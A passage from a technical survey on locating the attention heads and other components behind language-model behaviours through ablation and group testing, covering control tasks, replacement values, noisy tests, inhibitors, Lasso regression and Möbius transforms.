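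The usual remedy is an exclusion list of heads that the researcher never ablates. Bair and colleagues filtered universal heads out of their results this way. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses exclusion to separate two groups of heads that both help models learn from examples in a prompt. Before ranking the heads in either group, it removes the top 2% of the other.

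Excluding a head that breaks the behaviour alone doesn't cause the search to miss any larger minimal set, because such a head cannot belong to one. Excluding a head because it damages other tasks is riskier. Head 31 of layer 0 hardly affects maths by itself, but it could form a jointly responsible pair with another head. If it is excluded, the search tests none of its 1,023 pairs.

### Control tasks

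An exclusion list cannot prevent the general damage that comes from ablating many ordinary heads. Researchers detect this damage by running the ablated model on control tasks unrelated to the behaviour. When Bair and colleagues ablated their top five maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's score fell by 40.6 points on school-maths problems and 1.0 point on general tests. Ablating five random heads lowered the maths score by about 6 points.

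Comparing a set with random sets of the same size is a weaker check. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and blocks. But ablating a different task's circuit did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points for circuits found with EAP-IG and 5.4 for those found with another method. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which the models needed for every task.

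Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but less stable. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

Data and measurements need controls too. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) selected five heads on one part of the data and measured their effect on another, where their effect clearly exceeded the effects of 1,000 matched control sets. The paper also describes a programming error. Each layer mixes the outputs of its heads before passing them on, so code that zeroes a slice of the mixture does not remove an individual head. On a copying task, the faulty code and the correct code gave two sets of five most important heads, with no heads in common.

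Control tasks complicate group testing because they make the response non-monotone. If a test counts as positive only when maths fails and the control tasks survive, a pool with the responsible pair is positive, but adding a universal head makes it negative. Halving would then discard the pair. A safer rule is to record the result as "inconclusive" whenever the control tasks fail, and divide that pool into smaller ones. The researcher can split the pool into four parts and test all six combinations of two parts, so that every pair is still tested together.

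### What replaces the ablated output

The number of components that can be ablated at once also depends on the values that replace their outputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways ablation does damage. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the input, and only this damage measures what the component contributes. Spoofing inserts something misleading, such as a value that belongs to a different input or one that later layers never received in training.

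To reduce spoofing, they replace the output with the constant that does the least damage, which they find by gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement's expected damage is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest value.

The table compares the damage for the typical component of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, calculated from Li and Janson's figures.

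| Method | Replacement | Damage relative to optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | zero | 9.0 times |
| Resampled | the component's output on a random other input | 5.6 times |
| Mean | the component's average output | 3.0 times |
| Optimal | the least damaging constant | 1 |

If damage from unrelated heads added up, a model that can function with 51 heads zeroed could function with about 153 mean-ablated. The covering bound for pairs would then fall from 411 tests to 46. With optimal ablation, a pool could hold 459 heads, and the covering bound would fall below the counting bound. These are rough extrapolations from single components, and damage is unlikely to be additive over hundreds of heads. Optimal ablation also requires fitting the constants, and the best constants for a pool may differ from those for its individual members, so each test could require a short training run.

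A gentler replacement than zeroing can also change the result. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zeroing removes both a head's average output and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If the behaviour depends on the average output, mean ablation misses the head. In that paper's early experiments, mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads, so the main experiments used zeroing. The choice made little difference for Bair and colleagues' five maths heads, where zeroing lowered the score by 40.6 points and mean ablation by 36.3. It can matter much more for larger sets, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports circuits on which zeroing and resampling give different results.

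### A replacement that leaked the answer

Replacement values can also preserve a behaviour that the ablation should have removed. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied a model of the fruit fly's visual system that is wired according to a map of the fly's brain. The model has 64 cell types and 604 connections between them, and it estimates which way an image is moving.

Dhawan used a keep-only test to look for small sets of connections that suffice when all the others are ablated. A set passed if it reproduced the full model's response on at least six of eight clips. With zero ablation, a greedy search found no passing set of up to 60 connections in any of ten models. When each ablated connection instead carried its average signal over the clip, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median set size of 4.5 connections.

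But 13 of those 16 sets contained no path from the light-sensing cells to the output, so they could not have passed on any information about the image. The average signals came from the same clip that was shown to the model and differed from clip to clip, so they carried information about the movement to the rest of the network. A keep-only test makes this leak worse because it fills in about 600 connections at once.

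To remedy this, Dhawan computed the averages from clips showing movement in other directions. This made a moderate difference for single connections. On ordinary moving stripes, about 16 of the 20 most important connections were the same with both kinds of average, so a researcher who checked only single ablations might not notice the leak.

In group testing, this kind of leak causes false negatives, because ablating a pool that contains a whole minimal ablation set can fail to remove the behaviour. Taking the replacement values from a different prompt does not always prevent the leak. Li and Janson note that replacement prompts usually share most of their words with the original prompt, so the values may still carry useful information about it.

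### Searching fewer layers

Searching only part of the model can make small pools sufficient. Bair and colleagues compared their method with ProxySPEX, which also estimates how heads interact, and ran it only on layers 14 to 16. Those layers have 96 heads, which form 4,560 pairs. Dividing the heads into four blocks of 24 and ablating each pair of blocks together covers all the head pairs in six tests.

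Searching only those layers saves a lot of work, but it misses components in other layers. Earlier research had linked three heads in Llama-3.1-8B to arithmetic. Two are in layers 15 and 16, but the third is in layer 2, which the search does not cover.

Ablating each layer in turn is a poor way to choose where to search. It takes 32 tests, but only 3% of all pairs of heads are in the same layer. It also misses every pair in which one head takes over when the other is ablated, because heads in the same layer work in parallel, so the backup must be in a later layer. Ablating every pair of layers would catch these pairs of heads, but it takes 496 tests with 64 heads off in each, and every test that includes layer 1 would switch off two universal heads.

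### Grouping components into blocks

A researcher can also treat several components as one block and always ablate them together. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads share part of their computation in groups of four, and Bair and colleagues sometimes found several task-specific heads in one group. Using these groups as blocks reduces the number of candidate pairs from 523,776 to 32,640, which makes decoding easier.

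Grouping heads into blocks does not by itself allow a test to ablate more heads, however. A pool of 51 heads has room for only 12 blocks of four, which form 66 pairs, so covering all the pairs of blocks takes at least 495 tests. Grouping reduces the number of tests only if ablating a whole block does less harm than ablating four random heads, or if both heads in a jointly responsible pair are in the same block, because ablating that block alone then removes the behaviour.

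In Dhawan's search for connections that preserve the direction preferences of certain motion-sensing cells, adding one connection at a time failed in all ten models. Adding whole cell types, each with all its outgoing connections, succeeded in six, but 74% to 91% of the connections added in those six models were unnecessary. A positive block therefore needs further searching to find which of its members matter. Testing in blocks can also miss a cause that shares a block with a universal head, because excluding the block excludes the cause as well.

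### Narrowing the search from a known head

Adaptive narrowing saves the most tests when the researcher already knows one head in the pair. If that head is ablated in every test, each pool can include 50 others, and 21 pools cover the rest of the model. Repeatedly halving the positive pool then finds the other head in at most six tests, so the search needs at most 27 tests instead of 565.

The researcher might choose the suspect from earlier research or because ablating that head alone causes a small dip. If the suspect is the wrong head, all 21 pools may test negative even though a responsible pair exists. Trying 20 suspects takes up to 420 tests before any halving and examines only about 4% of the pairs. That is nearly as many tests as the fewest that could cover every pair.

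## Noisy and misleading ablation outcomes

Ablation tests can go wrong in several ways, such as when a replacement value leaks the answer and turns a positive test negative. The remedy depends on whether the error recurs when the researcher repeats the test. Random error arises because each test uses a finite number of prompts, and it averages out over fresh ones. Persistent error recurs whenever the researcher tests the same pool, for example because ablating its unrelated heads together pushes the metric below the cut-off. Systematic error comes from particular components that hide or reverse the effect of ablating others. Most of the theory of noisy group testing deals with random error.

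### The price of random error

In the symmetric noise model, each test gives the wrong outcome with probability ρ, independently of all other tests. A test then reveals at most 1 − H(ρ) bits of information instead of one, where

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

To identify one of M possibilities reliably, the researcher therefore needs about log₂ M/(1 − H(ρ)) tests, which is the counting bound multiplied by 1/(1 − H(ρ)). Aldridge and colleagues note that this limit applies to both adaptive and non-adaptive schemes. An error rate of 1% adds 9% to the number of tests, a rate of 11% doubles it, and a rate of 40% multiplies it by 34. For one pair among 1,024 heads, an 11% error rate raises the minimum from 19 tests to 38.

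Inconclusive outcomes increase the number of tests needed much less than wrong ones do. If a share ξ of tests are inconclusive and the rest are correct, each test gives 1 − ξ bits on average. When 20% of tests are inconclusive, 25% more tests are needed. When 20% are wrong, 3.6 times as many are needed. This is another reason to record a test as inconclusive when the control tasks fail. The replacement test should use a different pool, because rerunning the same one may give the same result.

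### How many prompts to spend on each test

Using more prompts per test lowers the error rate, but this is not always the best use of them. Suppose the model solves 80% of problems when the behaviour is intact and 70% when ablation has damaged it, and the cut-off is 75%. With 100 prompts, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points when the behaviour is intact and 4.6 points when it is damaged. The error rates below assume that the measured accuracy is normally distributed.

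| Fresh prompts per test | False positives | False negatives | Average error rate | Bits per test | Prompts per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 27% | 29% | 28% | 0.14 | 173 |
| 100 | 11% | 14% | 12% | 0.47 | 212 |
| 400 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 1% | 0.92 | 435 |

Increasing the number of prompts in a test from 100 to 400 only doubles the information the test gives. With 10,000 prompts in total, tests of 25 prompts give at most 58 bits altogether, while tests of 400 give at most 23. To save prompts, it is therefore better to run many unreliable tests on different pools than a few reliable ones, provided that the decoder can handle the errors.

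The approximation becomes inaccurate when there are few prompts. With 25 prompts, the measured accuracy cannot equal 75%, and exact counting gives 22% false positives and 34% false negatives, so the noise is no longer close to symmetric. With one prompt, the outcome is whether the model got that problem right. An exact calculation gives 0.0097 bits per test, or about 103 prompts per bit. This continues the trend, but this plan would need thousands of pools.

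A more serious problem is the assumption that accuracy is always either 80% or 70%. Bair and colleagues measured a drop of about 6 points after ablating five random heads, which exceeds the 5-point margin in this example. Using more prompts would make the estimate of that drop more precise but would not make the drop smaller.

### How close fixed designs come to the limit

*Exact Thresholds for Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing* (Chen and Scarlett, 2024) gives the exact number of tests that the two standard random designs need under symmetric noise, when n is large and each responsible component breaks the behaviour alone. Both designs reach the limit of k log₂(n/k)/(1 − H(ρ)) tests when responsible components are very rare, and need more tests otherwise.

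Noise can partially mask a responsible head, so that even the best decoder reports an irrelevant one instead. Under symmetric noise, the best decoder chooses the set whose predicted outcomes match the most tests. Suppose only a few pools contain a responsible head J and no other responsible head, and noise has flipped some of their outcomes. Suppose an irrelevant head X is also in several pools that noise turned from negative to positive. Replacing J with X may then match more tests than the true set does, and the decoder will report X. With 1,019 irrelevant heads, there are many chances for one to fit the errors.

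For five responsible heads among 1,024, the leading term was 38 tests without noise. With Bernoulli pools, Chen and Scarlett's formula gives 61 tests at an error rate of 1% and 137 at 11%, whereas the information limit alone gives 42 and 77. As before, these large-n formulas are too low at this size. Even rare errors therefore add many tests to a fixed random design. Constant-column designs do somewhat better, and according to Chen and Scarlett, concurrent work by Coja-Oghlan and colleagues matches their threshold with a decoder that runs in polynomial time. No proof rules out a still better fixed design.

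### Decoders that tolerate errors

COMP cannot tolerate false negatives, because it permanently rules out every combination in a negative pool. In the earlier example with ten separate pairs and 500 pools, each responsible pair is in about 50 pools, and one false negative among them is enough to rule it out. If 1% of positive tests come out negative, each pair has a 40% chance of being wrongly ruled out. At 12%, almost all of them are. False positives do less harm, since they only reduce the number of negative tests COMP can use to rule out combinations.

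The simplest remedy is to report a component if a large enough share of its tests are positive, as in the noisy version of COMP that Aldridge and colleagues describe. Suppose five heads each break the behaviour alone, the error rate is 12%, and each head is in 100 of 600 pools. A responsible head's tests are positive 88% of the time, and an irrelevant head's about 57% of the time, mostly because its pools often include a responsible head. Reporting every head with at least 78 positive tests identifies exactly the five responsible heads more than 95% of the time. This takes 600 tests, whereas COMP needed 144 to reach 95% without noise.

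The DD decoder has a noisy version with two cut-offs. It first discards components that appear in too many negative tests. For each remaining component, it then counts the positive tests in which that component is the only remaining candidate, and it reports the components whose count is high enough. If the only errors are false positives, negative outcomes are still conclusive, so the first step can discard any component that appears in even one negative test. If the only errors are false negatives, one such positive test is enough to report a component in the second step.

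Likelihood decoding compares whole explanations instead of judging each component separately. If one pair of heads is jointly responsible, a computer can try all 523,776 pairs and choose the one that best matches the outcomes. Suppose each test switches off a random 71% of the heads, so that half the tests should be positive, and the error rate is 12%. The closest rivals are the 2,044 pairs that include one of the two responsible heads. Each predicts a different outcome from the true pair in 29% of tests, and fits the data at least as well only if at least half of those outcomes are wrong. Summing this probability over all rival pairs shows that 100 tests are enough to find the right pair at least 95% of the time, compared with an information limit of about 40 tests. A real model would not function with 724 heads off, but the calculation shows that noise alone does not make joint causes hard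 to find.

Trying every possible set is impossible for larger problems. Belief propagation avoids this by estimating a probability for each component and repeatedly updating it using the test outcomes and the current estimates for the other components in the same pools. Aldridge and colleagues report that it works very well in simulations, although it has no performance guarantees.

### Designs with spare tests

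A design can also guarantee the right answer despite up to a fixed number e of wrong outcomes, whichever tests they affect. *Efficient and error-tolerant schemes for non-adaptive complex group testing* uses a cover-free design that places every irrelevant combination in at least z pools that should test negative, where an ordinary design guarantees only one. If z is at least 2e + 1, at least e + 1 of those pools still test negative after e errors. A responsible set appears in at most e negative tests, because each of those results must be an error. The decoder therefore reports the combinations that appear in at most e negative tests.

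The design with 121 pools, which used quadratics modulo 11, guarantees each irrelevant head only one negative test, so a single error can produce a wrong answer. The same construction modulo 13 has 169 pools and puts each head in 13 of them. Five responsible heads can make at most ten of an irrelevant head's pools positive, so at least three are negative and the design tolerates one error. The construction modulo 23 has 529 pools and tolerates six errors, or 1.1% of the outcomes, which is the largest share this construction can reach.

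That is inefficient compared with the counting rule, which handled an error rate of 12% with 600 tests. The two differ because a worst-case guarantee has to cover errors concentrated on one head's pools, while random errors usually spread across the heads. Random pools and a counting rule are therefore a better choice for noise from a finite sample of prompts.

A design that is already large can be made to tolerate errors with relatively few extra tests. In an older bound for complex group testing, the number of tests was proportional to z. In their 2020 work on threshold group testing with a gap, Bui and colleagues replaced this factor with 1 + z/α. For ten pairs among 1,024 heads, α is about 71, so tolerating 35 errors (z = 71) only doubles the bound instead of multiplying it by 71. Their designs also keep Damaschke's guarantee for inconclusive counts.

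These schemes tolerate a fixed number of errors, but in practice the number of errors grows with the number of tests. Austhof and colleagues mention a 2018 result by Abasi that allows a constant fraction of the outcomes to be wrong. For ten pairs, the formulas in *Efficient and error-tolerant schemes* give a fraction of the order of 0.15% and a number of tests of the order of 10¹⁸, which is too many to run on a language model.

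### Errors in an adaptive search

In a halving search, a wrong outcome affects every later test. In the earlier example with eight components, the behaviour disappears only when D and F are both off. The first test ablates A, B, C and D and should be negative. If it is falsely positive, the search looks for the whole responsible set among those four and never tests F. Even if all later outcomes are correct, it records D, C, B and A in turn, and the contradiction appears only when it tests all four together again. With 1,024 heads, a false positive in the first test could make the search record hundreds of heads.

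A false negative usually does less damage to this search. If the second test, which ablates A to F, is falsely negative, the search records G and then finds F and D. It returns {D, F, G}, and ablating each pair from this set shows that G is unnecessary.

Repeating each test with fresh prompts and taking a majority vote reduces errors. A search for one pair takes up to 20 tests, so each test can have an error rate of at most about 0.25% if the whole search is to succeed 95% of the time. If each run uses 100 prompts and has an error rate of 12%, this takes nine runs per test, or up to 18,000 prompts for the search. Voting wastes information because a run with an accuracy of 60% counts the same as one with 74%. Counting the correct answers over 600 prompts per test is about as reliable and takes up to 12,000 prompts, compared with an information-theoretic minimum of about 4,000.

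Backtracking can save more tests. Before splitting a range of positions, the researcher retests its two ends: the prefix that stops just before the range should be negative, and the prefix that includes all of it should be positive. If either result is not as expected, the search returns to the previous, larger range. A mistake then adds a few tests instead of ruining the search. A more refined method keeps a probability for every position, splits the list at the point with half the total probability on each side, and updates all the probabilities after each outcome.

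*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) studies a version of this problem that suits graded damage. Given n coins sorted by their unknown chances of landing heads, the task is to find where the chance crosses a target, to within a margin ε. For ablation, each coin is a prefix of the list of attention heads, and a flip is one prompt that the model may get wrong. Earlier work showed that the number of flips must grow as log n/ε², so halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts. Gretta and Price's algorithm achieves the best possible constant factor for large n. It assumes that ablating a longer prefix never makes the model more accurate.

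*Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (Teo and Scarlett, 2021) builds on noisy binary search to find several responsible items. In the paper's experiments, this method needed far fewer tests than the best non-adaptive methods, but nearly every test depends on the one before. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (2018) proves upper and lower bounds for adaptive schemes under symmetric noise. Aldridge and colleagues describe the approach behind these bounds and explain that two rounds can be enough. The first finds most of the responsible items, and the second searches the remaining items for any that were missed while repeatedly testing each reported item alone.

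Retesting only the positive pools is especially useful when pools are small. The earlier design for finding one pair had 553 pools of at most 48 heads, and the pair may make only one of them positive. With 100 prompts per test, about 58 other pools would test positive by mistake. Retesting all the positive pools with 400 fresh prompts leaves 0.4 false positives on average. This takes about 79,000 prompts, compared with 221,000 if every pool gets 400 from the start. However, the two rounds together have a 15% chance of missing the true pool. A more lenient cut-off in the first round would reduce this risk but require more retests.

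### When repeating a test does not help

Rerunning a deterministic model on the same prompts with the same pool ablated gives the same results, including any errors. Using new prompts removes errors caused by the choice of prompts, but not those caused by the choice of pool. For example, if a pool of 51 heads contains A and B, and ablating the other 49 is enough to break the behaviour, the pool will test positive on almost any set of prompts, even if A and B are irrelevant.

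Standard group testing theory usually assumes that errors are independent between tests and that, apart from random noise, the outcome depends only on how many responsible items are in the pool. Aldridge and colleagues call the second assumption "only defects matter". They cite examples by Furon in which it fails and the information per test shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. Ablation violates this assumption whenever unrelated heads add to the damage.

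The remedy is to change the surrounding heads, because repeating the test on the same pool shows only that its result is reproducible. The researcher can choose several random sets of 49 other heads and test each set alone, with A, with B and with both. If 10% of such sets break the behaviour by themselves, five different sets will all do so only about once in 100,000 trials. Five positive results with A and B in different surroundings are therefore strong evidence that the pair jointly breaks the behaviour, provided that most of the surroundings test negative without the pair and with only one of its members.

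Fixed random designs already test each head or pair alongside many different sets of other heads. This makes persistent errors behave more like random ones, so a counting rule can average over them. A covering design that tests each pair only once lacks this advantage, but running it again with the heads shuffled tests every pair alongside a new set of heads.

### Components that bring the behaviour back

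Some components have the same misleading effect in many pools. Suppose head A adds 3.0 to the model's lead for the right answer, head N subtracts 2.5 and the rest of the network adds 1.5, for a total of 2.0. Ablating A lowers the lead to −1.0, so the test is positive. Ablating N as well raises the lead to 1.5, and the behaviour returns. The response is not monotone, and every pool that contains both A and N gives a misleading negative result.

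Group testing with inhibitors describes this situation. *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors* (Ganesan, Ebrahimi et al., 2014) traces the model to problems in blood testing and drug discovery, where some compounds block the detection of others. A test is positive if its pool contains at least one responsible item and no inhibitor. In the notation of *Two Models of Nonadaptive Group Testing for Designing Screening Experiments*, where P is the set of responsible items and I is the set of inhibitors, a pool G is positive when G ∩ P ≠ ∅ and G ∩ I = ∅.

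COMP fails here because a single pool containing both A and N clears A. Ganesan and colleagues observe that inhibitors act like noise that sometimes turns a responsible item's tests negative. Their decoder therefore classifies each head by the share of its tests that are positive. It labels the head an inhibitor if none are positive, responsible if the share is high, and irrelevant if the share is in between. For example, if there are five responsible heads and two inhibitors, and each pool includes each head with probability one sixth, a responsible head's tests are positive 69% of the time, an irrelevant head's 42% of the time, and an inhibitor's never.

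This takes on the order of d log n tests to find d responsible items, with a small chance of failure, as long as the inhibitors don't greatly outnumber them. A fixed design that never fails and identifies both the responsible items and the r inhibitors takes on the order of (r + d)³ log n tests. For five responsible heads and two inhibitors, that is 50 tests versus 3,430, before constant factors.

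If the researcher already knows a responsible head, A, finding an inhibitor, N, is straightforward. *Sublinear decoding schemes for non-adaptive group testing with inhibitors* (2018) gives a method for the case of one responsible item and one inhibitor. With 1,024 heads, each head gets its own ten-digit binary code, and each digit has two pools, one for the heads with a 1 and one for the heads with a 0. For each digit, the pool containing A tests negative if N is also in it, which means that A and N have the same digit, and positive if they differ. The ten outcomes and A's code together give N's code. Each pool ablates 512 heads, so a real search would have to use smaller pools.

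In *A framework for generalized group testing with inhibitors*, Bui, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2018) describe weaker kinds of inhibitor, which cancel an effect only when enough of them, or a particular combination, are in the pool. They also introduce hybrid items, which can act as responsible items or as inhibitors depending on circumstances, like the two cancelling components in the earlier toy network. Combining all the types gives more than seven million versions of the problem. They propose using the framework to classify biological neurons, which can excite the cells they connect to, inhibit them or, in a few cases, do both. They leave it to future work to determine exactly when a hybrid item switches roles.

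The basic inhibitor model assumes that one inhibitor cancels any number of responsible components, which is too strong an assumption for most networks. In the example above, if another head B also added 3.0 and the rest of the network subtracted 1.5 instead of adding it, the lead would again be 2.0. Ablating A and N would leave a lead of 1.5, but ablating B as well would lower it to −1.5, so ablating N would no longer restore the behaviour. Describing this requires the size of each effect, which the next section uses.

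Varying the pool helps with inhibitors too. In a random pool of 51 heads that contains A and B, a given inhibitor is present about 5% of the time. If the design tests A and B together only once and the inhibitor is in that pool, repeating that test will never reveal the pair. If the researcher shuffles the heads and runs the design again, the chance that the inhibitor is in the pair's pool both times is about 0.2%.

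How often A and B test positive across random surroundings also indicates what is wrong. If they test positive in about 95% of them, an inhibitor may cause the negative results. If they do so in only about 5%, the responsible set may have a third member, such as a backup head that compensates for A and B unless it is ablated too. In both cases, the researcher can keep A and B ablated and search the surroundings for the head that changes the outcome.

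## Using the size of the effect instead of a yes or no

In the last inhibitor example, ablating head N restores the behaviour when only A is off but not when A and B are both off. But ablating either A or B always lowers the model's lead for the right answer by 3.0, and ablating N always raises it by 2.5, so three single ablations are enough to predict the result of every combination.

The cut-off also caused the difficulty in the threshold example, where five heads each add 1.0 to a lead of 2.5. All 1,024 single ablations are negative, but five of them reduce the lead to 1.5, which a researcher who records the lead would notice. When a larger pool is ablated, the size of the drop shows how many of the five heads it contains, while the yes-or-no outcome shows only whether it contains at least three.

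A number can also carry more than one bit of information, which is the most a yes or no can give. Suppose accuracy varies between pools with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, depending on which heads are off, and the random error in each measurement has a standard deviation of 4 points. If both are normally distributed, a measurement gives ½ log₂(1 + 12²/4²), or about 1.7 bits.

Redundant heads are still not easy to find when the researcher records the size of the effect. In the first example of a redundant pair, ablating both heads lowered the lead from 5.0 to −1, but ablating either one alone lowered it by only 0.2. Larger pools may reveal the pair, depending on how often both heads are ablated together and how the researcher analyses the measurements.

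### Compressed sensing with Lasso

Compressed sensing is a set of methods for reconstructing a long list of numbers from a few measurements, which is possible when most of the numbers are close to zero. Bair and colleagues used it to find the heads behind an ability. Their list has one number x_j for each head j, the change in accuracy when that head is off. They model test i as

y_i = β₀ + Σ_j Φ_ij x_j + ε_i,

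where y_i is the measured accuracy, β₀ is the accuracy of the intact model, Φ_ij is 1 if pool i contains head j and 0 if not, and ε_i is an error term. Φ is the same table of zeros and ones as a group testing design.

The method assumes sparsity and additivity. Sparsity means that only a few heads have a sizeable x_j. Additivity means that ablating several heads lowers accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects. Bair and colleagues claim additivity only for the few important heads, and only approximately. Any effect that heads have only in combination becomes part of the error term.

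With 100 tests and 1,024 heads, there are far more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many lists fit the data. Lasso, a form of linear regression, selects one by minimising

(1/2M) Σ_i (y_i − β₀ − Σ_j Φ_ij x_j)² + λ Σ_j |x_j|,

where M is the number of tests. The first part measures how badly the list fits the results. The second is a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which tends to make most of them exactly zero. Suppose accuracy falls by 30 points when A and B are off, by 30 when A and C are off, and not at all when C and D are off. One explanation is that A alone costs 30 points. Another is that B and C each cost 30 and ablating D gains 30. Both fit perfectly, but their coefficients add up to 30 and 90 in absolute size, so Lasso prefers the first.

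In theory, finding k important heads among n takes on the order of k log(n/k) measurements, the same order as for yes-or-no tests when each responsible head acts alone. Bair and colleagues cite this result only as informal motivation. They set the penalty λ low because higher values can make every coefficient zero, leaving no heads to rank. They then report the five heads with the most negative coefficients.

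They tried random (Bernoulli) pools and balanced pools, which resemble the constant-column design. If 100 random pools each contain 2% of the heads on average, about 136 of the 1,024 heads will be in none of them. With balanced pools, each head is in about two pools.

### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

The table shows how far performance fell after Bair and colleagues ablated the five heads that each method found. The figures are in percentage points, except for swearing, where they are the percentage decrease in swear words.

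| Task | Greedy search (5,120 tests) | One at a time (1,024 tests) | Random pools | Balanced pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 55.4 | 47.9 | 39.5 (200 tests) | 48.4 (100 tests) |
| Programming | 20.0 | 17.0 | 9.4 (200 tests) | 16.0 (200 tests) |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 (400 tests) | 85.4 (200 tests) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 28.3 (100 tests) | 34.5 (100 tests) |

On maths, balanced pools did as much damage as the one-at-a-time search while using a tenth as many tests, and nearly as much as greedy search while using a fiftieth as many. However, the 48.4-point drop is on the high side. Over three random seeds, the average drop was 40.6 points with 100 tests, 44.1 with 200 and 52.4 with 300. On average, balanced pools therefore nearly match greedy search with 300 tests, which is still far fewer than greedy search uses.

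These counts exclude the tests needed to find good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 pools, each with 1%, 2% and 5% of the heads ablated, and keeping the combination whose top heads do the most damage. Running all nine combinations separately takes 1,800 pooled tests, more than ablating every head once would take. Pooling therefore saves tests only if the researcher already knows roughly which settings work. The best pool size on this model also varied by task, from 1% of the heads for programming and swearing to 2% for maths and 5% for rhyming.

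The lists of heads are less reliable than you would expect from the drops. For maths, Bair and colleagues treated the top heads from the one-at-a-time search as the right answer and measured what share of them the pooled method recovered.

| Tests | Of the top 2 | Of the top 5 | Of the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 200 | 67% | 40% | 27% |
| 300 | 67% | 53% | 27% |

Their explanation is that only two heads matter much. Ablating just head 13 of layer 15 and head 21 of layer 16 lowers the maths score by 35 points, and the other heads on each list have small effects and are hard to rank. This is plausible, but with 100 tests the method found on average only one of those two heads. The comparison also cannot show whether the method misses joint causes, because the one-at-a-time search misses them too.

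The effects of even the two main heads do not seem to be additive. Ablating head 13 of layer 15 alone lowers the score by 28.1 points, and ablating the other head as well lowers it by only about 7 more. Yet the one-at-a-time search ranked the other head first, which suggests its own effect is at least as large. For swearing, ablating head 2 of layer 11 cut the number of swear words by 82%, while ablating it together with the next four heads from the one-at-a-time search cut it by only 60%. With just 12 prompts, some of that difference may be noise. Lasso can still find all three heads because each has a large effect by itself.

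### What linear regression makes of a joint cause

Now suppose that ablating A and B together lowers accuracy by J, while ablating either one alone has no effect. Each head enters each pool independently with probability p. The pair has no effect in tests where A is not ablated. When A is ablated, B is also ablated in a fraction p of the tests, so accuracy is lower by pJ on average. Linear regression therefore gives A and B a coefficient of −pJ each.

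The formula for a regression slope gives the same result. Let a and b equal 1 when A and B are ablated and 0 otherwise, so the pair contributes −J·a·b to the accuracy. The slope for A is

Cov(−Jab, a) / Var(a) = −J(p² − p³) / (p − p²) = −pJ.

Since heads enter the pools independently, adding the other heads to the regression does not change this value when there are many tests. If A also has an effect of its own, the two effects add. For a set of s heads that matter only together, each member's coefficient is −p^(s−1)·J, which shrinks quickly as the set grows. The Lasso penalty shrinks these coefficients further.

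The table applies this to a joint effect of 40 points. The last column estimates how many tests it takes for the coefficient of a head in the pair to reach four times its standard error, which makes it likely to stand out among 1,024 heads. This estimate assumes a measurement error of 4 points and no effects from other heads.

| Share of heads ablated | Coefficient in a pair | Coefficient in a triple | Tests per pool with both heads of the pair | Tests for a clear signal from the pair |
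|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 points | 0.016 points | 2,500 | about 21,000 |
| 5% | 2 points | 0.1 points | 400 | about 1,700 |
| 10% | 4 points | 0.4 points | 100 | about 350 |
| 50% | 20 points | 10 points | 4 | about 50 |

At the 2% that Bair and colleagues used for maths, the pair's coefficients would be 0.8 points, compared with 28 for the strongest single head. Their design is also unlikely to test a given pair at all. The chance that at least one of 100 pools of 20 heads contains both A and B is less than 4%. If none does, A and B are never off at the same time, and no analysis of the measurements could find their joint effect.

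If both heads in the pair are in the same pool, accuracy in that test falls by 40 points, ten times the measurement error. Lasso has no term for the pair, so it attributes the drop to one or more of the 20 heads in the pool or treats it as error. A researcher can do better by comparing each result with the regression's prediction, then halving any pool whose accuracy is far lower than predicted. This needs only one pool that contains the pair, instead of a reliable average over many. But the covering bound still applies, so covering every pair with pools of 20 takes at least 2,757 tests.

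Ordinary regression would work well with half the heads ablated, since each member of the pair would show half the joint effect. But a whole language model doesn't function with 512 heads ablated, so this is possible only when searching a small part of the model.

### Giving each combination its own term

A more general approach adds a term for every combination of heads. For the redundant pair with leads of 5.0, 4.8, 4.8 and −1, A and B each have a term of −0.2. Adding both terms to the intact model's lead of 5.0 predicts a lead of 4.6 with both heads off. The measured lead is −1, so the pair gets its own term of −5.6. The researcher predicts the lead for any pool by adding the terms of all the combinations inside it to the intact model's lead.

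This is a Möbius transform, which can describe any response exactly, whether or not it is monotone. The term for a set T is

F(T) = Σ_{S ⊆ T} (−1)^(|T| − |S|) f(S),

where f(S) is now the measured value with S ablated. With n components there are 2^n terms, so the method is practical only if nearly all of them are zero.

Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, found that this is roughly true in several small cases. They masked the inputs of three models rather than the models' internal parts. With about 20 inputs, a few thousand of the roughly one million terms reproduced the models' outputs almost perfectly. In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" each have a negative effect on the sentiment score, but the two together have a strong positive effect.

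Their algorithm, the sparse Möbius transform, uses group testing to find the terms that are not zero. It starts from a fully masked input, so a term describes what a combination contributes when all its members are present:

1. **Sort the combinations into bins.** The researcher chooses b pools of inputs and runs the model with every possible selection of these pools masked, 2^b runs in all. A Möbius transform of the results gives one value per bin. The bin of each combination depends on which of the b pools contain at least one of its members. These are the outcomes that ordinary group testing would give if the members were the responsible items.
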